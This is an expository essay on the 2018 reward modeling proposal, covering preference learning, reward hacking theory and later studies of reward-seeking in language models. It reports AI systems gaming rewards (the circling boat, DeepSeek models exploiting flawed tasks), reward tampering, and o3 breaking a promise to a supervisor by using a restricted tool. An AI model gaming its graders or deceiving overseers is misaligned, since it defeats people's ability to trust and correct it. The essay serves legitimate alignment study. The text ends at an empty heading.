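# Reward modeling as proposed in 2018: its design and its two core assumptions

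## Reinforcement learning and the problem of writing a reward function

Reward modeling is a method for training an AI system to do what a person wants when nobody can write the goal as a formula. A person judges samples of behavior, a separate model learns to predict those judgments, and the AI system learns by trial and error to behave in ways that the model scores highly. Developers of language models rely heavily on this method. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) describe reward models as a training target for instruction following, reasoning and safety.

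In November 2018, six researchers at DeepMind proposed scaling reward modeling up from video games to tasks too complex for a person to judge unaided. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), they called this a research direction and said explicitly that it might fail. They wanted to remove the need for somebody to write the reward function, a difficulty for anyone who applies reinforcement learning outside a game.

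### Agents, policies and rewards

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. If the job is answering someone's emails, the *agent* is the system that does it, and its *environment* consists of the mailbox, the web browser and the people who write in. At each step the agent receives an observation (such as the text on the screen) and takes an action (a keystroke or a click). It chooses actions using its *policy*, which assigns a probability to each possible next action given everything the agent has observed and done so far. Even a single reply requires a long series of these choices, such as which websites to open, which links to click and which characters to type, as Leike pointed out in the Future of Life Institute interview *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019).

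The *reward function* is a rule that gives a number to what the agent does. Training makes the actions that led to high numbers more probable and the others less so. What the algorithm tries to maximize is the reward over the whole run, usually with later rewards counting for less:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a number a little below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward that arrives a hundred steps from now counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. The algorithm works the same way whatever the reward measures, whether that is a count of spelling mistakes or a count of satisfied correspondents.

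An Atari game keeps a score and a game of Go has a winner, and either can serve as a reward. Answering email has no such built-in measure, and the obvious substitutes quickly fail. If a developer gives one point for each email answered, a policy that replies "Thanks, noted" to everybody will do very well. If the developer then subtracts points when a correspondent complains, the best policy becomes one that agrees to every request. The developer could keep amending the reward, but each change covers only a failure that somebody has thought of, and Leike and colleagues remark that there are emails a personal assistant should never write at all.

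Physical tasks add another obstacle. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. The reward function would have to use the robot's sensor readings as its input, and it is unclear how to define a well-scrambled egg in terms of those readings. Machine learning researchers had faced a milder form of the problem for years. They commonly measured translation quality with the BLEU score, which counts how many short runs of words a translation shares with a human reference. Leike and colleagues call such measures poor proxies that produce degenerate results when a system optimizes them directly.

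### Move 37 and the circling boat

A designer can respond by writing the rule more carefully or by forbidding any behavior that looks strange. Such a ban would also rule out good moves that people don't expect, like the one the 2018 paper cites from DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. In March 2016 AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. On move 37 of the second game it played a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally against an opponent's stone, on the fifth line from the edge of the board. Go teachers tell their pupils to play that move only on the third or fourth line. David Silver, who was in Seoul with the DeepMind team, recalls in an interview reprinted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) that some players thought the operator had made a mistake. DeepMind estimated the chance that a human would have played the move at 1 in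 10,000, a figure Google published after the match. AlphaGo won that game and the match, 4–1, and professionals have since taken up ideas from its successor's play.

The contrasting example is CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game on which OpenAI trained an agent. Most people understand the aim to be finishing the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the way. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect success in the race well enough. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes how the agent instead turned in a wide circle in a lagoon, timing each lap to knock over three targets as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% higher than human players without needing to finish the course.

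Leike, in the Future of Life Institute interview, put the two cases side by side: both times an AI system did something that a human would not have done, and what separates them is the goal of the task. That is worth taking literally. In both cases the training worked, in the sense that it found behavior with high reward, and no amount of looking at the reward alone would tell the brilliant move from the useless circling. In Go the reward function happened to be complete, because winning is all that anybody asks of a Go program. In CoastRunners the score was a stand-in for something else. (The 2018 paper cites the boat as a case of exploiting a bug in the simulator, which is not quite right. OpenAI's account mentions no bug. The game handed out points as its rules provided, and the mistake was the assumption that points would track racing.)

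If the boat were rewarded only for finishing, it would have nothing to learn from until it first reached the finish, which an agent that starts by steering more or less at random may almost never do. Designers therefore add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping. According to DeepMind (2020), the reward for hitting targets changed which policy was best for the boat, as shaping rewards can do unless they are "potential-based". Roughly, a potential-based reward gives the agent points as it gets closer to the finish and takes them away as it moves back, so a closed loop earns nothing. This works for a race because someone can define "closer", but nobody can define it for writing a tactful email.

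### Reward hacking

Researchers call what the boat did *reward hacking*, which means getting high reward in a way that the designer did not intend. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) explains that a formal objective only attempts to capture the designer's informal intent, so a solution can satisfy the objective without fulfilling the intent. One cause is Goodhart's law, by which a measure that correlates with success in ordinary conditions may stop doing so once a system optimizes it hard. The CoastRunners score, for example, probably did correlate with racing well among people who played the game normally. Dharna and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that earns reward for reducing visible clutter and may put things in the wrong cupboards and under the tables.

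Leike and colleagues distinguish two ways this can happen. In *reward gaming*, the agent exploits a flaw in the reward function, as in the boat race. In *reward tampering*, it interferes with the machinery that computes the reward. For example, a player of Super Mario World can run arbitrary code from inside the game, so an agent could in theory give itself a higher score. They thought the known cases of tampering were somewhat contrived. A more accurate reward function would help against gaming, but tampering calls for more secure software and hardware.

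Could a careful designer find a stand-in that is merely incomplete and never harmful? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the question a precise form. Write $R$ for the true reward, $\tilde R$ for the stand-in, and $J(\pi)$ for the total reward that a policy $\pi$ can expect. The stand-in is *unhackable* if a gain on it never means a loss on the true reward:

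$$J_{\tilde R}(\pi') > J_{\tilde R}(\pi) \;\Rightarrow\; J_R(\pi') \ge J_R(\pi)$$

for every pair of policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$. Hardly anything meets this condition. Leave aside a stand-in that ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. Then, if the agent may follow any policy at all, including those that choose partly at random, the condition holds only when one of the two reward functions is constant, meaning that it gives every policy the same total. The reason is geometric. Expected reward is a linear function of how often the agent visits each situation and takes each action there, so each reward function amounts to a direction in which things improve, and unless two such directions coincide there is always some step that goes uphill on one and downhill on the other. The theorem guarantees only that a bad step exists. Whether training takes it depends on the task, the algorithm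 and how hard one pushes.

Language models take such steps too. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a comparison of two related DeepSeek models on tasks that contained exploitable flaws. DeepSeek-V3 exploited them 0.6% of the time, and R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning, did so 13.9% of the time. The comparison covers one model family under one test protocol, and the survey treats it as only suggestive. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapted a set of small grid puzzles, each with a visible reward and a hidden safety objective, and found that leading models scored high on the visible reward but poorly on the hidden objective, without any training on the puzzles. An agent can fail a hidden objective simply because it doesn't know about it, which is close to what happens when a developer's reward function leaves something out.

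### From intentions to a learned reward

If the difference between move 37 and the circling boat is what people wanted, then the agent's training has to draw on what people want. Leike and colleagues call this the *agent alignment problem* and ask, "How can we create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions?" The user is one person, and a solution is a policy whose behavior matches that person's intentions.

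The person could in principle watch the agent and type in a reward at every step. Christiano and colleagues rule this out because the agents they had in mind need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which would take too much of a person's time to score. The person could also demonstrate the task for the agent to copy, but some behavior is hard for a human to demonstrate, such as the gait of a robot with many joints and a very nonhuman body. The remaining option is to collect a modest number of judgments and train a *reward model* to predict how the person would judge everything else. These predictions are then used in place of the reward function.

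The usual judgment is a *preference comparison*, in which a person looks at two outputs and picks the better one. In the 2017 experiments, the outputs were video clips of the agent, one to two seconds long, and the person could choose either clip, call them equal, or decline to compare them. For the email agent, they might be two drafts of a reply turning down an invitation. Christiano and colleagues preferred comparisons to scores out of ten because people were more consistent when comparing. Most people would struggle to say whether a draft deserves a 6 or a 7, and their standard for a 7 may change over an afternoon, but they can often say which of two drafts they would rather send.

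Turning these choices into numbers takes a statistical model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every output has a hidden score $r$ and that the probability of a person preferring A to B depends on the gap between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If the reward model gives draft A a reward of 2 and draft B a reward of 1, the difference is 1. Since $\sigma(1) = 1/(1 + e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$, the model predicts that the person will choose A 73% of the time. Rewards of 102 and 101 would give the same answer because only the difference matters, as Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Equal rewards give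 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often one beats the other.

Fitting the model works in the opposite direction, from choices to scores. The reward model begins with more or less arbitrary scores. For each comparison, training computes a penalty, $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability the model assigned to the person's choice. If the person picks A in the example, the penalty is $-\log 0.73$, or about 0.31. If the person picks B, it is $-\log 0.27$, or about 1.31. Training then adjusts the model to raise the chosen draft's score relative to the other's. The size of this adjustment is proportional to the probability the model had assigned to the other outcome, so it is larger when the choice was unexpected (0.73) than when it was expected (0.27). Because the reward model is a neural network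 rather than a table of scores, each adjustment also changes the scores of similar drafts, including drafts nobody has compared. For text, developers typically start from a language model and add a small final layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and its answer.

The formula simplifies human judgment. People make mistakes even when the right choice is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers were random. This lowers the 73% above to about 71% and keeps any prediction from passing 95%. Other simplifications are harder to correct. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce the pattern. Lambert notes in *On "Preferences" and Preference Data* that real preferences can be circular in this way when the choices are complex, that they shift with framing and over time, and that a reward model reduces honesty, tone, length and taste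 to one number. The formula also treats an even split between two drafts as a sign that they are about equally good, though half the judges may love the draft that the other half cannot stand.

Learning a reward function from human judgments had already worked by 2017, when Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots without access to the true reward. People judged less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environment.

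A learned reward function still only approximates what the user wants, and an agent can hack it as the boat hacked the score. The 2018 proposal therefore depends on two assumptions, that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough and that for many tasks judging an outcome is easier than producing it. Seven later cases test the design and these assumptions. Direct preference optimization and the training of DeepSeek-R1 test whether developers need a separate reward model. The first assumption is tested by reward models that did well on benchmarks but badly in training, and by the 2025 version of GPT-4o, which learned from many users' ratings rather than from a single user, as in the 2018 paper. The other three cases test the second assumption: people grading models trained to win their approval, programs checking mathematical proofs and software, and alignment research, for which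 no clear test exists.

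## The proposed system of user, reward model and agent

The 2018 design by Leike and colleagues connects a user, a reward model and an agent in a loop. The reward model and the agent train at the same time, so the user keeps giving feedback while the agent learns. Companies have since put many people in the role of the user.

### One email, two rounds

Suppose the agent has to decline a wedding invitation for the user. It practices in a test mailbox, and each attempt produces a *trajectory*, the full record of what the agent observed and did, including the calendar entries it opened and the words it typed. The user compares a few dozen pairs of attempts. In one pair, draft A reads "Can't come", while draft B thanks the hosts and explains, truthfully, that the user will be abroad that weekend, and the user picks B. After this first batch of comparisons, the reward model gives drafts like A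 a reward of about 0 and drafts like B about 2.

The agent then writes thousands of replies that the user never sees. The reward model scores each one, and reinforcement learning makes the agent more likely to write the kinds that score high. One of these replies, draft C, uses a funeral that never took place as an excuse. The user has never compared a draft with an invented funeral to any other, so the reward model has to extrapolate. Draft C is warm and gives a reason, like the drafts the user preferred, so it scores 3, and the agent becomes more likely to invent funerals.

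In the second round, the user compares pairs drawn from the agent's current behavior, including C and B. C scores 1 higher than B, so by the Bradley–Terry formula the reward model predicts a 73% chance that the user will choose C. The user chooses B. Because the model gave that choice only a 27% chance, its scores shift considerably. After several similar comparisons, C scores 1.2 and B scores 2.4, which lowers the predicted chance of the user choosing C to 23%. As the agent continues training, false excuses receive less reward than true ones and become rarer. If another problem appears, a third round would address it.

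The user's time is limited, so it matters which pairs the user sees. Leike and colleagues wanted the agent to help decide when it needs feedback, using estimates of uncertainty. One way to get such estimates is to train several reward models on the same judgments and compare their scores. If the models give similar scores to "Can't come" but very different scores to the draft about the funeral, the user should be shown the funeral draft.

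### Separating the goal from the behavior

The reward model learns what to achieve, and the agent learns how to achieve it. Leike and colleagues say that separating the two has three advantages, but they list four. The first is that it saves the user time. In the example, the user judged a few dozen pairs, while the agent practiced on thousands of replies.

Another advantage concerns *credit assignment*, the problem of working out which earlier actions led to a good or bad result. If the agent took 400 actions to produce draft B, the user doesn't have to say which of them helped. A common family of algorithms, called policy gradient methods, works this out by repetition. In its simplest form, the update after each attempt is

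$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(R - b)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

$\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy's neural network, $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, and $h_t$ is everything the agent had observed and done before that step. $R$ is the reward for the attempt, $b$ is the average reward of recent attempts, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the update. Each term in the sum points in the direction that makes one action more probable. If a reply scores above average, every action in it therefore becomes slightly more probable, even a pointless one such as looking up the weather. But pointless actions turn up in poor replies about as often as in good ones, so over thousands of attempts their adjustments roughly cancel, while the adjustments for useful actions add up.

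Separation also lets a developer test the two parts separately. If the email agent keeps inventing funerals, the developer can look up what the reward model gives them. A high score means that the reward model is wrong and needs more feedback. A low score means that the reward model is right and the agent has not yet learned from it. Atari games allow a more exact check because they have a true score. Borja Ibarz and colleagues compared learned rewards with true scores in nine games, in results that Leike and colleagues reproduce. The two agreed well in Beamrider, Hero and Q\*bert, and badly in Private Eye, Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge. No such answer key exists for email, where the nearest substitute is a set of the user's own judgments held back from training. (Some later methods drop the separate reward model, and with it this kind of test.)

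The remaining advantage is that developers can switch to a more capable agent as reinforcement learning improves, without teaching the goal again. This advantage is the most attractive commercially, but the 2018 paper's own evidence casts the most doubt on it.

### Why the user has to stay involved

Ibarz and colleagues froze their best fully trained reward model for an Atari game and trained a new agent from scratch against it. The agent's score according to the reward model rose, but its actual game score fell sharply. The reward model had worked well enough while the first agent was learning, but the new agent found behavior that the model overrated, and there was no further feedback to correct the model.

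That experiment closely resembles pairing a new agent with an old reward model. The goal carries over, but a stronger agent will presumably search more thoroughly for whatever scores well, so the reward model needs fresh judgments of the new agent's behavior. Leike and colleagues recommend feedback during training because it keeps the reward model up to date with the situations the agent actually reaches and lets the user correct attempts at reward hacking.

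Feedback on the agent's actions arrives only after the agent has taken them. This is tolerable when the agent is working in a test mailbox, but much less so when it is a robot that might injure somebody. In such cases the reward model has to be right about situations the agent has never visited. The 2018 paper suggests asking the user about hypothetical situations, perhaps described in words, and training other agents to find weaknesses in the reward model for the user to review. It also suggests blocking some actions outright, since an agent may accept a large penalty to reach a larger reward.

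Early successes in games and simulations did not show whether reward gaming could be overcome in practice. Leike and colleagues called this "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling".

### An argument that a suitable reward function exists

Despite that weakness, they hoped that reward modeling would address a class of safety problems at once, including agents that stop people from switching them off, cause damage unrelated to their task, or cheat when unsupervised. Users don't want any of this, so a reward function that fully captured what users want would penalize all of it, though such a function may not exist.

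Leike and colleagues give a short proof that it does. Let $H$ be the set of histories (records of everything the agent has observed and done) in which the agent behaves as it should. Now define a reward function that checks every few steps and pays

$$r(h_t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } h_t \in H \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A misdeed stays on the record, so an agent that has misbehaved fails every later check. A policy that never leaves $H$ collects the maximum, and a policy that sometimes leaves it can expect less. Every optimal policy therefore stays in $H$ with probability 1. (The paper asks only that $H$ not be empty. Where chance plays a part, the proof also needs some policy that can stay in $H$ however events turn out.)

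The argument shows that a sequence of numbers can express good behavior, but it doesn't help anyone find those numbers. Computing $r$ requires a test of whether a history belongs to $H$, and if anyone could write that test for tactful emails, there would be no need for a reward model. The paper lists three open questions: whether the reward model can represent $r$, whether it can learn $r$ from a reasonable amount of data and generalize correctly, and whether the trained agent's behavior ends up close enough to $H$. The proof also doesn't cover a reward function that is only nearly right. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues implies that a change in policy can increase the reward under such a function while decreasing the true reward.

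### Imitation, inference and step-by-step feedback

Leike and colleagues compared their design with several others, which they thought researchers could pursue in parallel or combine with it. The most obvious is *imitation learning*, in which the agent copies people who do the task well. An agent that copies good behavior closely enough should be safe. But it needs examples from people who can do the task, whereas people can often judge work they couldn't do themselves. Some of what makes an expert good, such as drawing an analogy with a problem from another field, never shows in the expert's actions. Even a perfect imitator would improve on the expert only in speed and consistency. They concluded that imitation was unlikely to stay competitive, though imitators might serve as research assistants in the meantime.

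*Inverse reinforcement learning* also begins with human behavior but tries to infer the reward function behind it. Behavior doesn't determine the reward, however. A function that assigns zero reward to everything fits any behavior, because it makes every policy optimal. The method also assumes that people act directly on their preferences, which is a slow way to communicate them. Somebody who wants coffee at 8 every morning can say so in one sentence instead of making it for several days while a robot watches. A later variant treats the user and the agent as partners in a game in which only the user knows the reward function. Leike and colleagues objected that users don't know their own reward functions in that sense, because if they did, they could write them down.

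The third alternative keeps human feedback but applies it to individual actions, as the TAMER and COACH families of algorithms do. A user could teach a robot to do a backflip this way without being able to do one. Agents trained like this look only one step ahead, so they have less incentive to carry out long plans, including harmful ones. However, credit assignment goes back to the user, who has to recognize a good action before its result is known. That may be manageable for a backflip. With the email agent, the user would have to judge whether opening a particular web page was a good move, and the agent could hardly find a better method than the user already had in mind.

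Reward modeling does well in these comparisons, but mostly if judging results is easier than producing them. For tasks that a person cannot judge alone, the paper proposes that earlier agents help with the judging. The comparisons also reflect what Leike and colleagues wanted from a solution. They wanted it to be *scalable*, so that it still works for agents that outperform people in many domains, and *economical*, because developers will be tempted to build unsafe agents if safe ones cost more or perform worse. They also wanted it to be *pragmatic*. Just as physicists flew people to the moon without a unified theory of the forces, the paper aims for enough trust to say confidently that new systems are more aligned than current ones.

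A new system could meet that last standard by being better aligned than the old one and still be more dangerous, if it is also much more capable. Leike and colleagues acknowledged elsewhere in the paper that an agent's ability affects how much misalignment is tolerable. They presented the proposal as a list of research questions whose answers would show whether reward modeling scales, and they warned readers not to mistake it for a plan that would produce aligned agents if carried out. They also set aside whose preferences an agent should follow, how to weigh one user against another, and when an agent should disobey.

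### Whether a known reward reveals an agent's aims

Leike and colleagues also concluded from the separation of goal and behavior that if we understand the reward function, we know what the agent is optimizing for, and so whether its intentions match the user's. They did allow for a *reward-result gap*, a difference between the reward an agent receives and the reward it appears to pursue. They attributed this gap mostly to shortcomings of training, such as rewards that come too rarely or an agent that explores too little. If these were the only causes, better training would close the gap.

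Knowing the reward function may not be enough to predict what an agent will do. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a well-known example in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right. People understood the reward function correctly, and the agent's behavior during training fully satisfied it. But a developer who knew the reward would have wrongly predicted that the agent would go after the coin wherever it was.

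Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that researchers should expect this sort of thing. In the update rule above, the reward $R$ is a multiplier that sets how strongly to reinforce what the agent has just done. The policy doesn't observe it when choosing an action. Turner imagines a person who presses a reward button whenever an agent puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever produced the behavior, such as recognizing trash and grabbing it, but doesn't automatically produce an interest in the button. If the agent later works out what the button does, Turner expects it to leave the button alone, because pressing it would gradually turn the agent into one that no longer puts trash away.

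There is an obvious reply: training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, so it ought to produce agents that seek reward. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in the environment, agents that go to red objects do equally well. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this effect in language models using an equation that George Price devised in 1970 for natural selection. In its simplest form,

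$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w}$$

where $z$ is the amount of some trait in an individual, $w$ is its number of offspring, and the bars denote averages. With reward in the place of offspring, a trait spreads if it goes together with reward, whether or not the reward function takes any notice of it. If the drafts that thank the hosts also happen to contain exclamation marks, exclamation marks will spread too.

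In a note added in 2023, Turner says that the argument addresses policy gradient methods in which the agent learns no explicit model of its environment. According to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a question that a reader posted in response, the writer gwern considers reward to be the target for a broad range of algorithms. The 2018 paper discusses agents that plan by predicting possible futures and scoring them with the reward model. Such an agent uses the reward model to make decisions, and it would be strange to deny that the agent optimizes it. Turner also mentions two complications that matter more now than they did in 2022. Training on many tasks might reinforce thinking about reward, since that is useful in all of them, and Turner had not yet analyzed what happens when training starts from a language model. Such a model has been trained on a lot of text about how developers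 grade AI systems.

Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, set out to measure whether a language model's behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards, which they call *reward-seeking*. The grader may be a reward model, an automatic test or a monitor. Observing the model's behavior isn't enough to detect reward-seeking, because when the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model acts the same as one that follows the developers' wishes. Telling the model in its prompt what the grader rewards isn't reliable either, since a capable model may disbelieve the claim or recognize that it is being tested.

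The researchers therefore trained the beliefs in. They wrote synthetic news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and further trained two copies of the same model on them. One copy read that graders reward a certain way of writing a loop in Python and that users (or, in other versions, OpenAI's leadership) prefer another. The second copy read the reverse. Both then did ordinary programming tasks. The measure is

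$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where $f$ is the first way of writing the loop, $\neg f$ is the second, $G$ is the grader and $D$ is the opposing authority. The first term is how often the model writes $f$ when it believes that the grader likes $f$ and the authority doesn't, and the second is how often it does so with those beliefs swapped. Using two copies matters because reading a lot about one coding style might make any model use it more. Here both copies read about both styles, and only the question of who prefers which differs.

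They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run without safety training. Later versions followed the grader more. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership and involved no grader, the gap changed comparatively little, so the model was not simply becoming more obedient to everyone.

A second experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) reports that a late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time if it had read that graders reward finishing the task, and 9% if it had read that they reward honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version already broke the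 promise about 87% of the time before reading any documents, so the change in its behavior came from the belief that graders reward honesty.

The method also worked on models whose tendencies the researchers knew. Redwood Research, another safety organization, had trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to hack its rewards, and that version had a grader gap of 86 points, against 33 for the ordinary version. The o3 evidence is narrower, since it comes from one training run and the strength of the trend varied from task to task. In a project for a training course, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards, and did not find the effect. A single course project cannot overturn the o3 result, but it is a reason not to assume that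 every such run has the same effect.

If o3 and Olmo 3 do differ, one possible reason is how varied their training was. *Physics of RL*, a study of a simplified mathematical model, proposed that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely, and that enough diversity can make it dominate even if it starts out very rare. This might happen because diversity limits how often any narrow trick is reinforced. In 100,000 practice attempts on email alone, a trick that works only for email can be reinforced up to 100,000 times. If the same attempts are spread evenly over 1,000 kinds of task, each task's own trick can be reinforced at most 100 times, while a habit of working out what the grader rewards can still be reinforced all 100,000 times. Testing this idea on real models requires a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. Apollo Research's *Toward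 a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and others, including coauthors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a general framework for measuring this.

The 2018 claim is therefore true of training but unreliable about the agent. Somebody who understands the reward model knows which behavior training will strengthen. But an agent with a perfect score may be pursuing the user's goal, something that merely accompanied it, or the grader's approval, and these lead to different behavior once circumstances change or the grader is gone. Højmark and colleagues recommend checking for reward-seeking at several points during training. If varied training does encourage reward-seeking, these checks matter most for the general-purpose agents that the 2018 proposal was meant to scale to, because those agents have to practice on many kinds of task.

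## The two assumptions and the arguments about them

An agent that pursues exactly what its reward model scores highly will give the user what they wanted only if the reward model has learned the user's intentions correctly and the user can tell good work from bad. Leike and colleagues stated each condition as an assumption. The first is: "We can learn user intentions to a sufficiently high accuracy." The second is that for many tasks we want solved, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior."

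Either assumption can fail while the other holds. A user may recognize a tactful email at once and still end up with a reward model that rewards exclamation marks. A reward model may also predict every choice a user makes between pairs of Finnish translations, even though the user speaks no Finnish and picks the longer one each time.

### Learning fuzzy concepts from labels

Most people can work out what others want, even though this requires understanding vague notions like tact or tidiness. Machine learning has had considerable success with vague notions too. Nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels make a cat rather than a dog, but a neural network can learn the difference from enough labeled photographs. Leike and colleagues thought it reasonable to expect that a model could also learn whatever notions it needs to understand its user. They added that some intentions may have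 no crisp definition and would then have to be taught by example.

Leike and colleagues knew that the neural networks of 2018 did badly on inputs unlike their training data, and that an adversary could fool them with small changes to an image. They called these problems "relevant but not contradictory" to the assumption, which requires only that some large enough model and some training method can learn the user's intentions accurately enough. In that form the assumption is hard to refute, and the practical question is how much the human judgments would cost. A developer with unlimited judgments could store the right reward for every situation in a table, but with only a few thousand, the model has to generalize. Leike and colleagues estimated that annotating every film over 40 minutes long on the Internet Movie Database, about 500,000 hours of footage, would cost roughly $50 million.

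The comparison with cats is imperfect because a photograph labeled "cat" almost always shows a cat, while a user's choice of one email over another is only evidence of what the user wants. People get tired, misread things and fall for flattery.

### Inferring wants from choices

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner* $p$, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$, and tries to infer $R$ from it. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows $\pi$ completely, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so more data would add nothing.

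Even this observer cannot recover $R$. Suppose the user always picks emails that thank the hosts. The user may want to be polite and choose accordingly, may have no preference and pick the thank-yous out of habit, or may want to offend the hosts and get it wrong every time. These explanations predict the same choices, however long the observer watches. Any reward function fits any behavior, because the planner may ignore the reward function.

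The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation, and Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes the explanation out. By this measure the habit account does very well. It consists of a description of the behavior plus a reward that is always zero, and no account that reproduces the behavior can be much shorter than a description of it. The account in which the user means to be rude is about as short as the sensible one, since the two differ only by a pair of minus signs:

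$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

Here $-p$ is the planner that does with any reward function what $p$ does with that function's negative. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that the sensible account is longer than the habit account because it has to record exactly where the person goes wrong. In one experiment, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of those people's preferences would have to include the size of each effect.

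The paper has a more natural example than a person who gets everything backwards. Alice has a strong hand at poker, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, and either of two opposite goals could explain why. She may want money and think, based on her cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win big and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand.

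Leike and colleagues cited this result as a difficulty for inverse reinforcement learning, but picking a draft is behavior as well. The Bradley–Terry formula gets around the problem by assuming that the user tends to pick the draft they want more and otherwise errs at random. If the user errs systematically, the formula counts the error as a preference. Suppose that flattery adds an amount $b$ to a draft's appeal:

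$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big([r(A)+b(A)] - [r(B)+b(B)]\big)$$

Suppose draft A is worth 1 to the user and its flattery adds 2, while draft B is worth 2 and has no flattery. The totals are 3 and 2, so the user picks A 73% of the time, and a reward model that fits these choices will rank A higher no matter how many comparisons it learns from. To separate $r$ from $b$, somebody has to decide what counts as a mistake, perhaps by giving more weight to choices the user still stands by a week later.

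Armstrong and Mindermann call such decisions *normative assumptions*. They conclude that people can read one another's wishes only because they share many of these assumptions. This weakens the everyday argument for the first assumption, because human success shows only that the task is possible for someone who already has the right normative assumptions. It doesn't show whether a model can learn them from the user's choices. The task may still be possible for a model, and Armstrong and Mindermann hoped that a few minimal assumptions, with enough data, would suffice.

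### Users in unfamiliar situations

In November 2018 Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety on the forum LessWrong, raised the possibility that in some situations the user is not just biased but has no reliable preferences at all. The exchange took place in the comments on *New safety research agenda* (Vika, 2018), the post announcing the agenda, where Leike was answering questions.

Dai argued that we know people to be safe judges only in a narrow range of circumstances. A very capable agent might quickly move its user out of that range by changing the user's surroundings in whatever way earned reward. Someone who can sensibly approve an email may be unable to judge a world that an agent has rapidly rebuilt, or may find a bad argument for it extremely persuasive. Reward models have similar trouble with unfamiliar drafts, as in the example of the invented funeral. The remedy there is to ask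 the user, but it is much less clear what to do when the user's own judgment is unreliable.

Leike called this "an obviously important problem" and said that people in the loop should at least notice when their judgment has become unreliable, so that they can ask for help or defer to some fallback. DeepMind was thinking about the problem, but it was outside the paper's scope. The paper focused on aligning one agent with one user because its authors thought that was the hardest technical part.

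Dai replied that restricting the problem to one user doesn't remove the difficulty. In Dai's example, the user is itself an AI system that has learned only part of a utility function (a rule that scores outcomes). It gives reasonable answers in familiar situations, and elsewhere a mixture of "I don't know" and random guesses. If a second agent steers the world toward whichever outcomes those guesses happen to score highest, a naive definition of alignment implies that it has done what the user wants. Dai allowed that assuming a reliable user might be good practice for the full problem, provided that researchers say clearly what would remain unsolved.

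That seems right, and the omission is a bigger problem for this proposal than for most. It hardly matters for wedding invitations, but the superhuman agents that Leike and colleagues had in mind are the ones most likely to put their users in unfamiliar situations.

### Knowing human values and scoring them reliably

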